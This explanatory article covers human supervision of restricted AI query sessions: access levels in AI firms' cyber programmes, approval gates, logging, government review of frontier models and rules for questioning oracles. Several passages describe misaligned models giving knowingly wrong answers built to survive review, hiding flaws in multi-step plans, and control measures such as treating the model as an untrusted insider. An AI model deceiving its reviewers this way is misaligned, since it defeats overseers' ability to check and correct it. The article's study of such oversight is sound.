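# Human supervision of AI query sessions: approval, access levels and review for high-stakes systems

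## What is a supervised AI query session?

A supervised AI query session is a limited period in which a person puts questions to an AI system and receives its answers while other people control who takes part, what goes in and what comes out. The person who wants the answer, the requester, has to pass one or more approval gates, where the system stops until someone with the authority to decide, the approver, lets it continue. These sessions are meant for restricted models, which only approved people or organisations may use (or may use without the usual refusals), and for questions whose answers could do serious damage if wrong. Supervision is slow and takes up skilled people's time, so it is poorly suited to routine tasks such as drafting emails.

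The idea comes from theoretical work in AI safety on oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a peer-reviewed paper in *Minds and Machines*, examined how people might control an oracle far more intelligent than themselves. Armstrong and his colleagues thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. Besides rules for choosing questions, they proposed that people use the oracle only through precisely defined bureaucratic steps, but they recognized that people work around bureaucracy.

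### One request from start to finish

Suppose an electricity grid operator wants a new protection setting for a substation. A protection relay detects faults by measuring the current on a line, and it opens a circuit breaker if the current stays above a set threshold for a set delay. The threshold must be above the heaviest normal load and below the weakest fault current. The delay must be short enough for the relay to act before its backup further up the network, which would cut off a larger area. In this invented case, a factory extension raises one line's peak load to 640 amperes, so the present threshold of 600 would disconnect a healthy line. The weakest fault current is 1,400 amperes, the backup relay waits 0.6 seconds, and company policy requires a gap of at least 0.3 seconds between the two relays. The operator asks a restricted model to propose a new threshold and delay.

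This request is relatively mild for a high-stakes one because engineers can simulate the proposal before they install it and can reload the old setting afterwards, although reloading does not undo an outage that happened in between.

The model only makes proposals. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote the joint guidance *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with seven partner bodies, and the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, announced it on 3 December 2025. The guidance advises infrastructure operators that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. It notes that companies typically use language models on the business side, sometimes on data exported from the control network. The model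 in this example is also on the business side and has no connection to the relay.

The operator needs access to the model before anyone can query it. The model's provider, sometimes with a government, decides which organisation and which of its people may use the model, and for what purpose. In this example, the provider allows two protection engineers to use the model for planning studies and gives the model no tools. A dated entry records the decision, the engineers' names, the permitted uses and an expiry date.

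One of the two engineers, the requester, writes the question and attaches the load forecast and the fault study. An approver who had no part in writing it reads the exact text before the model receives it, and can approve, change or refuse it. The approver checks whether the request fits the permitted use and examines the attachments closely. CISA and ASD's ACSC class network diagrams, schematics and asset inventories as data of lasting value to attackers, and advise against giving sensitive data to AI models, especially those hosted by outside parties. The approver therefore removes the substation's name and the wider network diagram. The approved text is filed with the approver's name, the time and the reason for the decision.

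The requester then runs the session at a locked terminal, a workstation that limits what enters and leaves the session and how long it lasts. (Some theoretical designs also put the person and the machine in a sealed room.) The terminal accepts the approved text and holds the answer in a store from which the requester cannot copy it. Somebody has to decide in advance how to handle follow-up questions, because if the requester may ask them freely, the approver has in effect approved only the start of a conversation. The terminal logs every input and output with a timestamp, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend for AI components in industrial plants generally. They also prefer that the plant push data outwards, so that the AI system has no standing route back into the control network.

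Suppose the AI returns a threshold of 800 amperes and a delay of 0.4 seconds. A second protection engineer, acting as approver for the output review, checks the threshold first and finds it comfortably between 640 and 1,400 amperes. The delay is too long. The backup relay waits 0.6 seconds, which leaves a gap of 0.2 seconds. That is less than the company's minimum, and both breakers might open in a real fault. The engineer shortens the delay to 0.3 seconds and simulates faults along the line again.

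Most of the paperwork for this stage already exists, because utilities coordinate their relays with or without AI. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, suggests in *Documenting Protection System Coordination Studies & Other PRC-027 Tips* that grid companies list each primary relay with its backup in a spreadsheet, document the results and any later changes, and consider a final review in case the coordination work introduced an error. It also finds a checklist helpful for recording who completed each milestone and when. The corrected setting goes through this process before a field engineer loads it into the relay. Releasing an answer and acting on it are separate decisions, made here by different people.

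The re-access review takes place before the next session. The reviewer compares the log with the approved text, looks for questions that nobody approved, and checks how the setting has performed in service, including whether the relay has since disconnected a healthy line. The reviewer also checks whether the model made the same error about delays in earlier sessions. The provider can see usage across all its customers, while the utility knows what happened on the line, so a review by either alone will miss something. They renew, narrow or suspend the access, and their written reasons become the first entry in the file for the next session.

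### Three dangers, and the stages that bear on them

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts the paths to harm by which party, if any, has bad intent, and this classification can be used to check what each of the five stages guards against. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias instilled by training and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. A requester's honest slip, such as attaching last year's load forecast,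 leads to harm in much the same way, and the same checks can find it.

At the substation, an employee with a grudge, or a thief with an employee's password, might misuse the model by asking for a setting that would leave the line unprotected. A misaligned model might propose a setting that works for every fault the reviewer simulates but fails under a condition the reviewer would not think to simulate.

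| Stage | Requester with harmful aims | Honest mistake | Model with an aim its operators did not intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | Keeps out people with no legitimate need | Limits use to trained engineers | Can withhold tools from the model |
| Query approved | Stops requests outside the permitted use | Finds stale or missing data | Withholds details the model does not need |
| Locked terminal | Blocks unapproved questions and copying | Little effect | Confines the model to a text answer |
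| Answer reviewed | Keeps harmful content from the requester | Simulation exposes a bad setting | Catches only flaws that the reviewer's tests can expose |
| Re-access review | Finds patterns across several sessions | Compares prediction with performance | May reveal a consistent slant over many answers |

The weakest protection is in the right-hand column. Ordinary testing works well against mistakes because they aren't deliberate attempts to evade it. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the model's abilities and the supervisor's grows. For sufficiently powerful systems, they would use AI to help human overseers. Their second line of defence is to treat the model like an untrusted insider in computer security, restricting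 its access and monitoring it constantly. By that reasoning, the locked terminal and the withheld tools matter more against a misaligned model than the engineer's simulation does, since they limit what the model can do whether or not anyone notices that its answer is wrong.

Shah and colleagues also consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of their programme. A grid operator should be cautious about adopting that ranking, because it covers only harm large enough to affect humanity as a whole. A regional blackout caused by a wrong delay falls far below that threshold. For the utility, a mistake is probably the most likely of the three dangers, and it is also the one the procedure handles best.

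The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap, since a misaligned system could recruit a malicious person to help it. It also lists a fourth category, structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems with no single party at fault. For example, twenty utilities could take similar settings from the same model and all fail in the same storm, even though each session might have been conducted properly.

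### Approving a question, an answer or an action

What a human approver can judge depends on whether approval happens at the question gate or the answer gate. At the question gate there is no answer yet, so the approver can assess only the purpose, the scope and the attached data, and a proper question may still produce a bad answer. At the answer gate the approver can check the content itself. Wrongly approving a relay setting does no harm until someone installs it, but with working instructions for a cyberattack, the harm begins when the wrong person reads them.

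Approving an action is harder still. An agent is a model that carries out steps with tools, and in the substation example it might be able to write settings to the relay directly. The approver would then face a request to change a value on a live device, perhaps one of dozens in a sequence, and the change would take effect as soon as they approved it. Where an AI system only makes recommendations, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators feed these into their existing change management process. Where it influences the controls directly, they urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise building in safety thresholds or readings from other sensors that bring a person into the decision.

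If engineers routinely load whatever the model proposes without simulating it, the model is in effect making the protection decision. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they would need to notice a bad proposal.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, recommends both a question gate and an answer gate for a feature called sampling. Sampling lets an outside program request an answer from the model in the user's application. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended that a person always be able to deny such a request, that users be able to view and edit the prompt before sending it, and that applications present the response for review before delivery. The protocol did not require any particular way for people to interact with the feature.

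Few applications adopted sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate roots, sampling and logging*, which makes the case for retiring it, lists human approval among the things that made it complex to build. Most developers evidently would not voluntarily take on the burden of approval at both ends of a query. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* dates the retirement to the specification of 28 July 2026, though sampling still works during a transition period. The case for retirement also includes the argument that sampling gave attackers an opening for prompt injection (planting instructions that hijack a model) and data theft, so retiring it was not necessarily just the loss of a safeguard. But the suggested alternative is for the outside program to call a model provider directly, which bypasses the user's application and its approval gate.

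No organisation has publicly described running all five stages together on an AI system, though a defence ministry or an AI company could be doing so without announcing it. Each public case covers one or two stages. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Officials were choosing users, but neither outlet reported that anyone would approve those users' individual questions or review the answers before release. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said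 it should not become the long-term default.

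## Who may query a restricted model, and at what access level?

Deciding who may use the system is the part of a supervised session that AI companies put into practice most openly in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief break in, and both may make nearly the same request. The companies therefore first check the requester and assign an access level, which is a defined combination of users, permitted uses and model capabilities.

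### What an access level fixes

The most detailed public rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which covers security professionals who use the company's Claude models. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the work they want to do. Approval does not carry over to other organisations' accounts, even under the same owner. In an approval email that one applicant made public, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the safeguards on the listed accounts to allow "the cyber use cases you described". In effect, the applicant's description becomes the permitted purpose, so a vague description leaves both sides unsure what Anthropic has allowed.

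By default, Anthropic lets an approved organisation work only on its own code, products and infrastructure. The organisation needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, only the approved firm's staff prompt the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

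The company's safeguards block fewer requests at higher access levels. Some prohibitions apply at every level, including those on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Higher levels lift only cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester (someone a company pays to attack its systems and report the weaknesses) faces the same biology safeguards as anyone else.

Organisations must generally accept logging to gain access, but there are exceptions. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable restricted models for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and its cyber programme requires by default that people can review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not support that review, and for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who are exempt from data retention. Exempt organisations can use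 the programme with no data retained, so the provider would have little information for its half of a later re-access review.

The substation engineers' approval had an end date, but neither Anthropic nor its competitor OpenAI publishes one for its cyber approvals. At Anthropic's entry level, the keys that let software reach the model expire after at most seven days, and the company will stop accepting them at that level on 15 December 2026. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that violates its policies. An approval therefore lasts until somebody notices a reason to end it, and noticing one depends on the logs.

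### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic initially chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced the early-access programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April 2026. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence.

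In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the common factor in their selection as the damage that a successful attack on their code could do. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting access. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

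Choosing partners by what they protect makes sense when places are scarce, but it is a poor guide to what an individual employee will ask. It also works only for a short list, and Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened three access levels to applicants, and it is moving Glasswing's existing members into the highest.

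Defense Access, the lowest access level, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access allows an organisation to develop exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) and to stage attacks on systems whose owners have agreed. An in-house team must provide proof of its employer's security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and of its own skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The customer controls this approval step, and Anthropic relies on the customer's word that it exists.

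Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to pay each other. Every applicant, even a power grid operator, must show which activities it can't carry out under Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government" and has no target date for finishing.

An administrator in the customer's organisation then usually has to assign the access to particular people. Anthropic limits the number of seats on its two upper levels. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds its limit, all of that organisation's workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

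An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for refusing an applicant, including a main business outside defensive security, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are considerations to weigh, so an applicant could not predict the result from them. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but the published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

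### One model with two sets of safeguards

A restricted model can share a base model with the public one. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that both came from the same base model, and that Mythos lacked the restrictions in areas like cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same division for the next pair on 1 September, with Fable 5.1 generally available and Mythos 5.1 open only to vetted partners.

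According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, users of Fable 5.1 who make high-risk requests in cybersecurity or the life sciences either get a refusal or are answered by one of Anthropic's Opus models. Vetted users of Mythos 5.1 face fewer of these restrictions. Outside the restricted fields, the difference between the models can be small. For the later 5.2 versions, Anthropic reported scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and it attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic published only the Mythos score.

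This arrangement lets Anthropic raise or lower a customer's access level by changing the safeguards, but anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards is using the restricted model. In June, reports that people could do so prompted the Commerce Department to order the company to cut off foreign users, and the company took Fable 5 offline worldwide for a time.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and the limits on GPT-6 Astra

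OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks in February 2026, then added levels for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for penetration testing and exploit development. An individual can apply only for Blue, and must be an adult with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account-security requirements or lose access.

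An organisation goes through more steps, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. It completes a form, an outside firm called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides whether to approve it. The confirmation lists the approved models and who may use them. The special access starts switched off, and an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. A user signed in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must also switch it on before making a request.

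Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI changed the default access level for automated requests. With earlier models, requests that specified no level received the highest one available to the project. Now such requests are subject to the standard refusals. The new default is safer because an engineer has to choose the extra permission deliberately, but the same engineer can choose it every time without anyone else's approval.

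An access level can reduce refusals on one model but not on another. Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on GPT-6 Astra they get the same refusals as the general public. Only Red lifts some of Astra's cyber refusals, and the same limits apply to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI advises Blue customers who need fewer refusals to switch to Sol or Luna, and says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for them too. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval in addition to Red, and by default OpenAI accepts software requests to it only from network addresses on an approved list.

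| Access level | Who may hold it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Exploit development and authorised attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems |
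| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on Sol, Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red with separate model approval | Organisations that OpenAI approves for the model | Use of GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI says that neither a contract nor a purchase entitles a customer to Daybreak. This discretion gives the companies a good deal of influence over the security industry, which they also sell to. A security firm that fails to get Red has to compete with firms that have it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

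### What Executive Order 14409 says

The US government took a role in these decisions during the summer. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Among other things, Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation after consulting other officials.

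The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that receive it early. The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. For example, a company that wants its partners to have a model on 1 October could give officials access during September. The order sets no limit on how long the company can then restrict the model to those partners.

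The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) concludes that 30 days is the maximum length of the review and that a developer may release a model before the evaluators have finished. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

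Taking part may have drawbacks for partners as well as for developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised companies that want to become trusted partners to engage carefully, because the government may ask them to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration.

In early August the White House said it had completed the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House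 does not plan to release the document, and one source said the arrangement relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

### The GPT-5.6 preview and the meaning of "voluntary"

Officials had already shown in June that they could influence access without a framework, when they approved OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6 Sol one at a time. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the request for a phased release came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. After OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against going ahead without the agreement of more agencies.

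The order describes developers and officials selecting partners together. According to Altman, the government could veto any customer in the preview. No published rule specified which agencies' agreement OpenAI needed or what those agencies required.

The practice may have spread to the companies' standing programmes. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and notes the official response that participation is "voluntary". That response is compatible with the order's disclaimer, and a developer remains legally free to release a model without asking. But it doesn't address the narrower claim that officials decide who is on the partner lists once a developer has agreed to take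 part.

The companies' later rules only partly support that claim. Under Anthropic's current rules, which already include the requirements for December 2026, the US government has a role in reviewing applications for Specialized Access. The rules mention no such role for the two lower levels and do not specify whose decision stands if the company and the officials disagree. OpenAI says it decides on Daybreak applications itself.

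A law-firm analysis on Mondaq questioned the word "voluntary" for a different reason. It pointed out that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order, although Anthropic had given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks. A competing developer that saw this has good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

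### The dispute over secret criteria

De Mooy (2026) makes the fullest case for publishing the rules in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but she objects to reviews that depend on officials' discretion. She argues that developers should be able to predict whether a model will be covered before they finish training it. When the review period ends, they should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She also argues that a developer that disagrees should receive written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and be able to appeal to another authority.

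She also wants published criteria for joining the list of approved organisations, which had roughly 100 members in August by her count. Researchers, small firms and civil society groups have little chance of negotiating a place on the list if they cannot read the entry conditions.

There are reasonable security grounds for keeping the tests themselves classified. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them and escape designation. A hostile government could learn from them which kinds of attack most worry US officials and which they haven't considered. De Mooy accepts much of this and draws her answer from export controls. For decades the US government published the technical limits above which its rules applied, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could tell whether it needed a licence without learning how the government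 would judge its product.

The comparison with encryption is weaker than it looks, because AI has no equally good number to publish. A previous federal rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and the EU's AI Act set one of 10²⁵. De Mooy acknowledges that developers can structure their computation to stay below such a line, and that cheap further training can change a model's capabilities without crossing it. She would therefore use any threshold only to trigger closer examination and let officials revise it as the technology changes. Some developers would still deliberately stay below a public threshold, but with a secret one, all developers, including honest ones, would have to guess where it lies.

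Release by default is also risky because reviewers who are short of staff, or who receive a model late, might run out of time to review the model that most needs attention. They could still invoke a legal power to stop its release, but they would need evidence that they had not yet had time to collect.

The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for who gets access and how long a review lasts, because disclosing either would not reveal a test. Anthropic already publishes the certificates and registry entries it accepts as proof from a security firm, and it limits forgery by preferring evidence it can check at an independent source. The government could publish a comparable list without revealing any of its benchmarks.

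An appeal process would be harder to add to the present arrangement, because an appeal requires a binding decision to challenge. Formally, the government has only given its views to a developer who asked for them, and the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. If officials set up an appeal process, they would be conceding that they refuse people. The companies give rejected applicants no more formal protection than the government does.

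### What an access level leaves open

An access level ties each query to a known user and a set of terms. If an approved tester uses the model to attack a stranger's network, the provider knows whose account it was and can show that the use was forbidden, if it kept the logs. Lifting refusals lets a model answer more questions but doesn't make its answers more accurate. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a vetted user has no reason to expect fewer factual errors from Mythos than the public gets from Fable.

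Anthropic had selected Glasswing's partners, but they still had to check the model's output. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and were working with outside specialists to sort through the model's findings. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws. OpenAI likewise tells organisations to name a human reviewer before their first Daybreak task, but it does not say what the reviewer should look for.

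These programmes would make little difference to the grid operator in the earlier example. A question about a relay's delay is not security work, so a generally available model would probably answer it for anyone with an account, including an engineer who had attached last year's load forecast. If the utility obtained Specialized Access, its staff could use the model to test attacks on the grid's control systems, but the model might still propose a relay delay that is too long.

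## What does approval before submission check?

An access level determines who may use a model and roughly for what, but the approver at the question gate decides whether a particular question is sensible to ask.

### The 2012 rules for choosing questions

*Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 paper on oracles, contains rules for choosing questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote them for a machine far more intelligent than the people using it, but most make sense for weaker systems too.

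One recommendation is to ask the narrowest question that will do. A narrow question leaves less room for unexpected content, and people can read up on the subject beforehand, so they are less likely to act on the answer in haste. Another is to avoid long conversations with no set aim, because a very intelligent system could use them to learn how a person reacts and then steer that person.

The best questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check without the oracle's help. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number is extremely slow, but anyone can multiply the proposed factors and compare the result. The authors would also start with solutions that people can reverse, so that a bad suggestion does limited damage.

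Designers of AI agents now use reversibility in a similar way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which software classifies each action by whether someone can undo it and how much damage it would do if wrong. The software blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person.

### Predictions and problems

Armstrong and his colleagues divide questions into predictions, which are about what will happen, and problems, which are about how to do something. They are more wary of predictions. For example, they consider a question about the consequences of extending copyright by fifty years. The true answer might be a slight loss of economic growth, or human extinction through a chain of events that nobody foresaw. The person asking can't tell beforehand which kind of answer they will get.

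A person who poses a problem chooses the goal and so has more control over the answer. The authors would be willing to ask how to build a hypersonic plane, but not how to take over the world or build a better AI. Where people could understand the answer, the authors would also add a condition, such as requiring a cancer cure to have no major side effects.

This distinction helps an approver foresee what kind of answer will come back, but not whether it will be right. Every solution includes a prediction that it will work. A plan also gives a misaligned model more places to hide a flaw than a single forecast figure does, because a plan has many steps. The condition about side effects works only to the extent that the model understands and follows it, so somebody still has to check for side effects.

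### Publishing the questions and voting on the answers

Another proposal is to publish all questions in advance. This would make it harder for a small group to use the oracle for its own benefit, and outsiders could object to an unwise question before anyone asked it.

It would be a mistake for a grid operator to publish its questions before the work is done, because an attacker could use them to find a line whose protection is about to fail. The operator could instead show the questions to a regulator in confidence, or publish them after the work is finished, but either way fewer people could object in time.

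The nine-tenths vote applies later, when people decide whether to carry out what the oracle suggests. In a panel of fewer than ten people, it requires unanimity, because eight out of nine is less than nine-tenths. It also blocks many good proposals. If each of ten members, judging independently, had a 90% chance of approving a sound proposal, it would pass only about 74% of the time. If a bad proposal had a 50% chance of fooling each member, it would pass about 1% of the time. The 1% figure depends heavily on independence, because a persuasive answer could mislead all ten members in the same way.

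### Where the rules fall short

A harmless question can get a harmful answer. An AI asked for a relay setting might give the right one but also recommend switching off the backup relay "to avoid conflicts". The approver would have done nothing wrong, and reading the question more strictly wouldn't have prevented this.

The checking rule also excludes much of what people would most want to ask. A reliable answer about where to build lines over the next thirty years would help an operator more than one relay setting, but checking it would take decades. Some valuable questions do pass, such as requests for formal mathematical proofs, which a computer can check line by line however hard they were to find. Even then, the check covers only the theorem as written, which may differ slightly from what the person who wrote it meant.

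Some effects are also hard or impossible to reverse. Nobody can make a reader forget how to build a weapon, and even a relay setting becomes harder to reverse once neighbouring utilities have adjusted their relays to match.

Armstrong and his colleagues acknowledge some of this. They saw no easy way to stop people close to an oracle from misusing it, because those people would have strong incentives to do so and any guardians appointed to stop them would face the same temptation. They also argue for the rules without testing how well people follow them or how much harm the rules prevent.

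Armstrong's later work relied more on the design of the oracle itself. In one design from *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017), the oracle can only pick from a short list of answers that people wrote in advance. This makes the oracle's answers about as narrow as they can be, and it works only where someone can write the list.

### What an approval record should contain

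To be useful later, an approval record has to show exactly what the person approved. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an AI agent's purchase of machinery after seeing the supplier, the quantity and the maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. The employee's identity check is still valid, but she hasn't approved the revised purchase. Tsipursky wants the record to identify the agent, the scope of its authority, the person who decided, the version that person saw and the decision. He also wants an explicit time limit.

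A record for a query session needs much the same contents. It should hold the exact text, the attached files, the purpose, the approver's name, the time of the decision and an expiry time. It should also include the model version and access level, because a model with fewer refusals may respond quite differently to the same text. A digital fingerprint (a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file) lets software confirm that the attachments are the ones the approver read.

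Any material change should void the approval. European payment law has a similar rule for online payments. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the code that authorises a payment is specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. Someone still has to define what counts as the same payee. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, notes that the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee and that an account number is one possibility.

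A material change is harder to define for a question than for a payment, because changing one word, such as "at least" to "at most", can reverse the meaning. Software can detect a change but cannot reliably judge whether it matters, and the requester is the wrong person to judge it. The safest rule is to send the request back for approval after any change to the text or the files. Even a corrected typing error then needs a second approval, which is tolerable when sessions are rare.

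Some tools let a person edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such controls. If an approver rewrites a question, however, nobody independent has read the final version. Deleting a substation's name is fairly safe, but if the approver changes a condition, the requester should confirm that the new wording is still correct, and another approver should read it.

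### How an approval goes out of date

An approval can become outdated even when the request it covers has not changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice that a company approves for payment shortly before it blocks the supplier. The payment request stays the same, but the approval no longer reflects the company's position. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan and an expiry time, and allows it to be used only once. Before acting, the software checks that these conditions still hold. It then marks the approval as used, and the approval stays marked even if the system crashes a moment later.

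In a query session, single-use approval also prevents a requester from submitting the same question twenty times under one approval and passing on only the answer they like best.

Zhang and colleagues also insist that the agent must not supply the standard the system uses to judge the agent's work. In a query session, this means the approver should read the request itself, not the model's summary of it. In comparative tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch blocked every incorrect change the researchers tried and let every correct run finish. These results show that software can hold an action to what somebody approved, but they don't show whether the approval was wise.

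Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals go out of date in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. An automatic checker judged each action when the controller proposed it and again at later steps. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were correct at first were wrong eight steps later. The length of a step differs between systems, and no human approvers took part, so the percentages do not apply to an office where someone approves a question in the morning and a colleague submits it in the afternoon.

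Their method for setting an expiry time is more useful here. It takes the distance between the current reading and the limit at which the approval would become wrong, and divides it by the average size of recent changes in the reading. This gives a rough estimate of how long the approval will last, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose the grid operator considers a query sound while the load forecast stays within 30 amperes of the figure in the text. If the forecast has been moving by about 5 amperes a week, the approval should last about six weeks.

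With this method, the rate of outdated approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%, but Shraga and colleagues note that the lower rate alone doesn't show whether the method identified the bad approvals or just rejected more approvals overall. They also warn that a sudden change can make the estimate wrong. For example, if a second factory applied for a connection tomorrow, the six-week estimate would no longer hold. An expiry time therefore works best with a check of the key facts just before submission.

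Software should also enforce the expiry. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, includes a control under which systems automatically remove or disable temporary accounts after a set period. Approvals can expire in the same way. If the approver never replies, the request should not go through by default. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design in which a rejection ends the operation and a timeout either ends it or keeps it on hold.

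### Dual authorisation

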